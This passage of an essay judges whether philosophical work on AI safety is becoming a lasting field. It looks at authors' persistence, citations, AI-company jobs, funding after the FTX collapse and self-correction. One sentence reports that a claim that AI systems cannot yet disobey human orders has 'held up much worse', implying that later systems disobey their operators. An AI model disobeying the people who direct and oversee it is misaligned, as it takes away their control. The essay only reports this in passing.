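Ten is a minimum, because some of the other 12 may also have written more. Only three of the ten are known to have been fellows at the Center for AI Safety, so the fellowship doesn't explain most of this persistence. But many of these works came out in the same year as the issue, and the authors may have written them at about the same time as their papers for it. Gabriel and Thorstad were also already working on AI before the call for papers. Goldstein and D'Alessandro are better evidence, since they came from other fields.

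It is too early to test whether people are following the advice of "adjunct US". Someone who started a tenure-track job in 2023 will probably not get tenure until about 2029, and could not safely stop working on AI before then.

Citations from outside philosophy would show that other researchers find the work useful. PhilArchive's totals can't show this, because the list doesn't record who is citing whom.

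Jobs at AI companies are another sign of outside interest, and Buckner says in most cases the companies listen to their philosophers. The Week also reports suspicions of "ethics-washing", or employing philosophers to look responsible. Thornley's joint paper in a machine learning journal is clearer evidence of outside interest.

Good work should also hold up as AI changes. Levinstein and Herrmann's main claim has held up in later tests, while Goldstein and Robinson's remark that AI systems can't yet disobey human orders has held up much worse. D'Alessandro's argument about moral duties has held up too, but this is weaker evidence of its quality because new models could hardly have refuted it.

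A lasting field should be able to survive the loss of a donor. The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship nearly fell through for this reason before it began. D'Alessandro wrote in the 2023 thread that Open Philanthropy stepped in to fund it after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to AI safety. There was no second philosophy fellowship. By contrast, the journal *Philosophy of AI* has two German sources of support. Löhr thanks both the Humboldt Foundation and a library service funded by Germany's public research funder. Philosophy of AI in general is fairly secure by this measure, while AI safety depends more on whether the universities that now employ its authors let them continue.

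Finally, researchers in a healthy field correct their mistakes. Thornley and his colleagues have rerun flawed experiments, and he has marked one of his own proposals as superseded and challenged what he considers a common mistake on the forums. These are good signs, but they all involve the same philosopher, so it helps that Thorstad has criticized Thornley's theorem.
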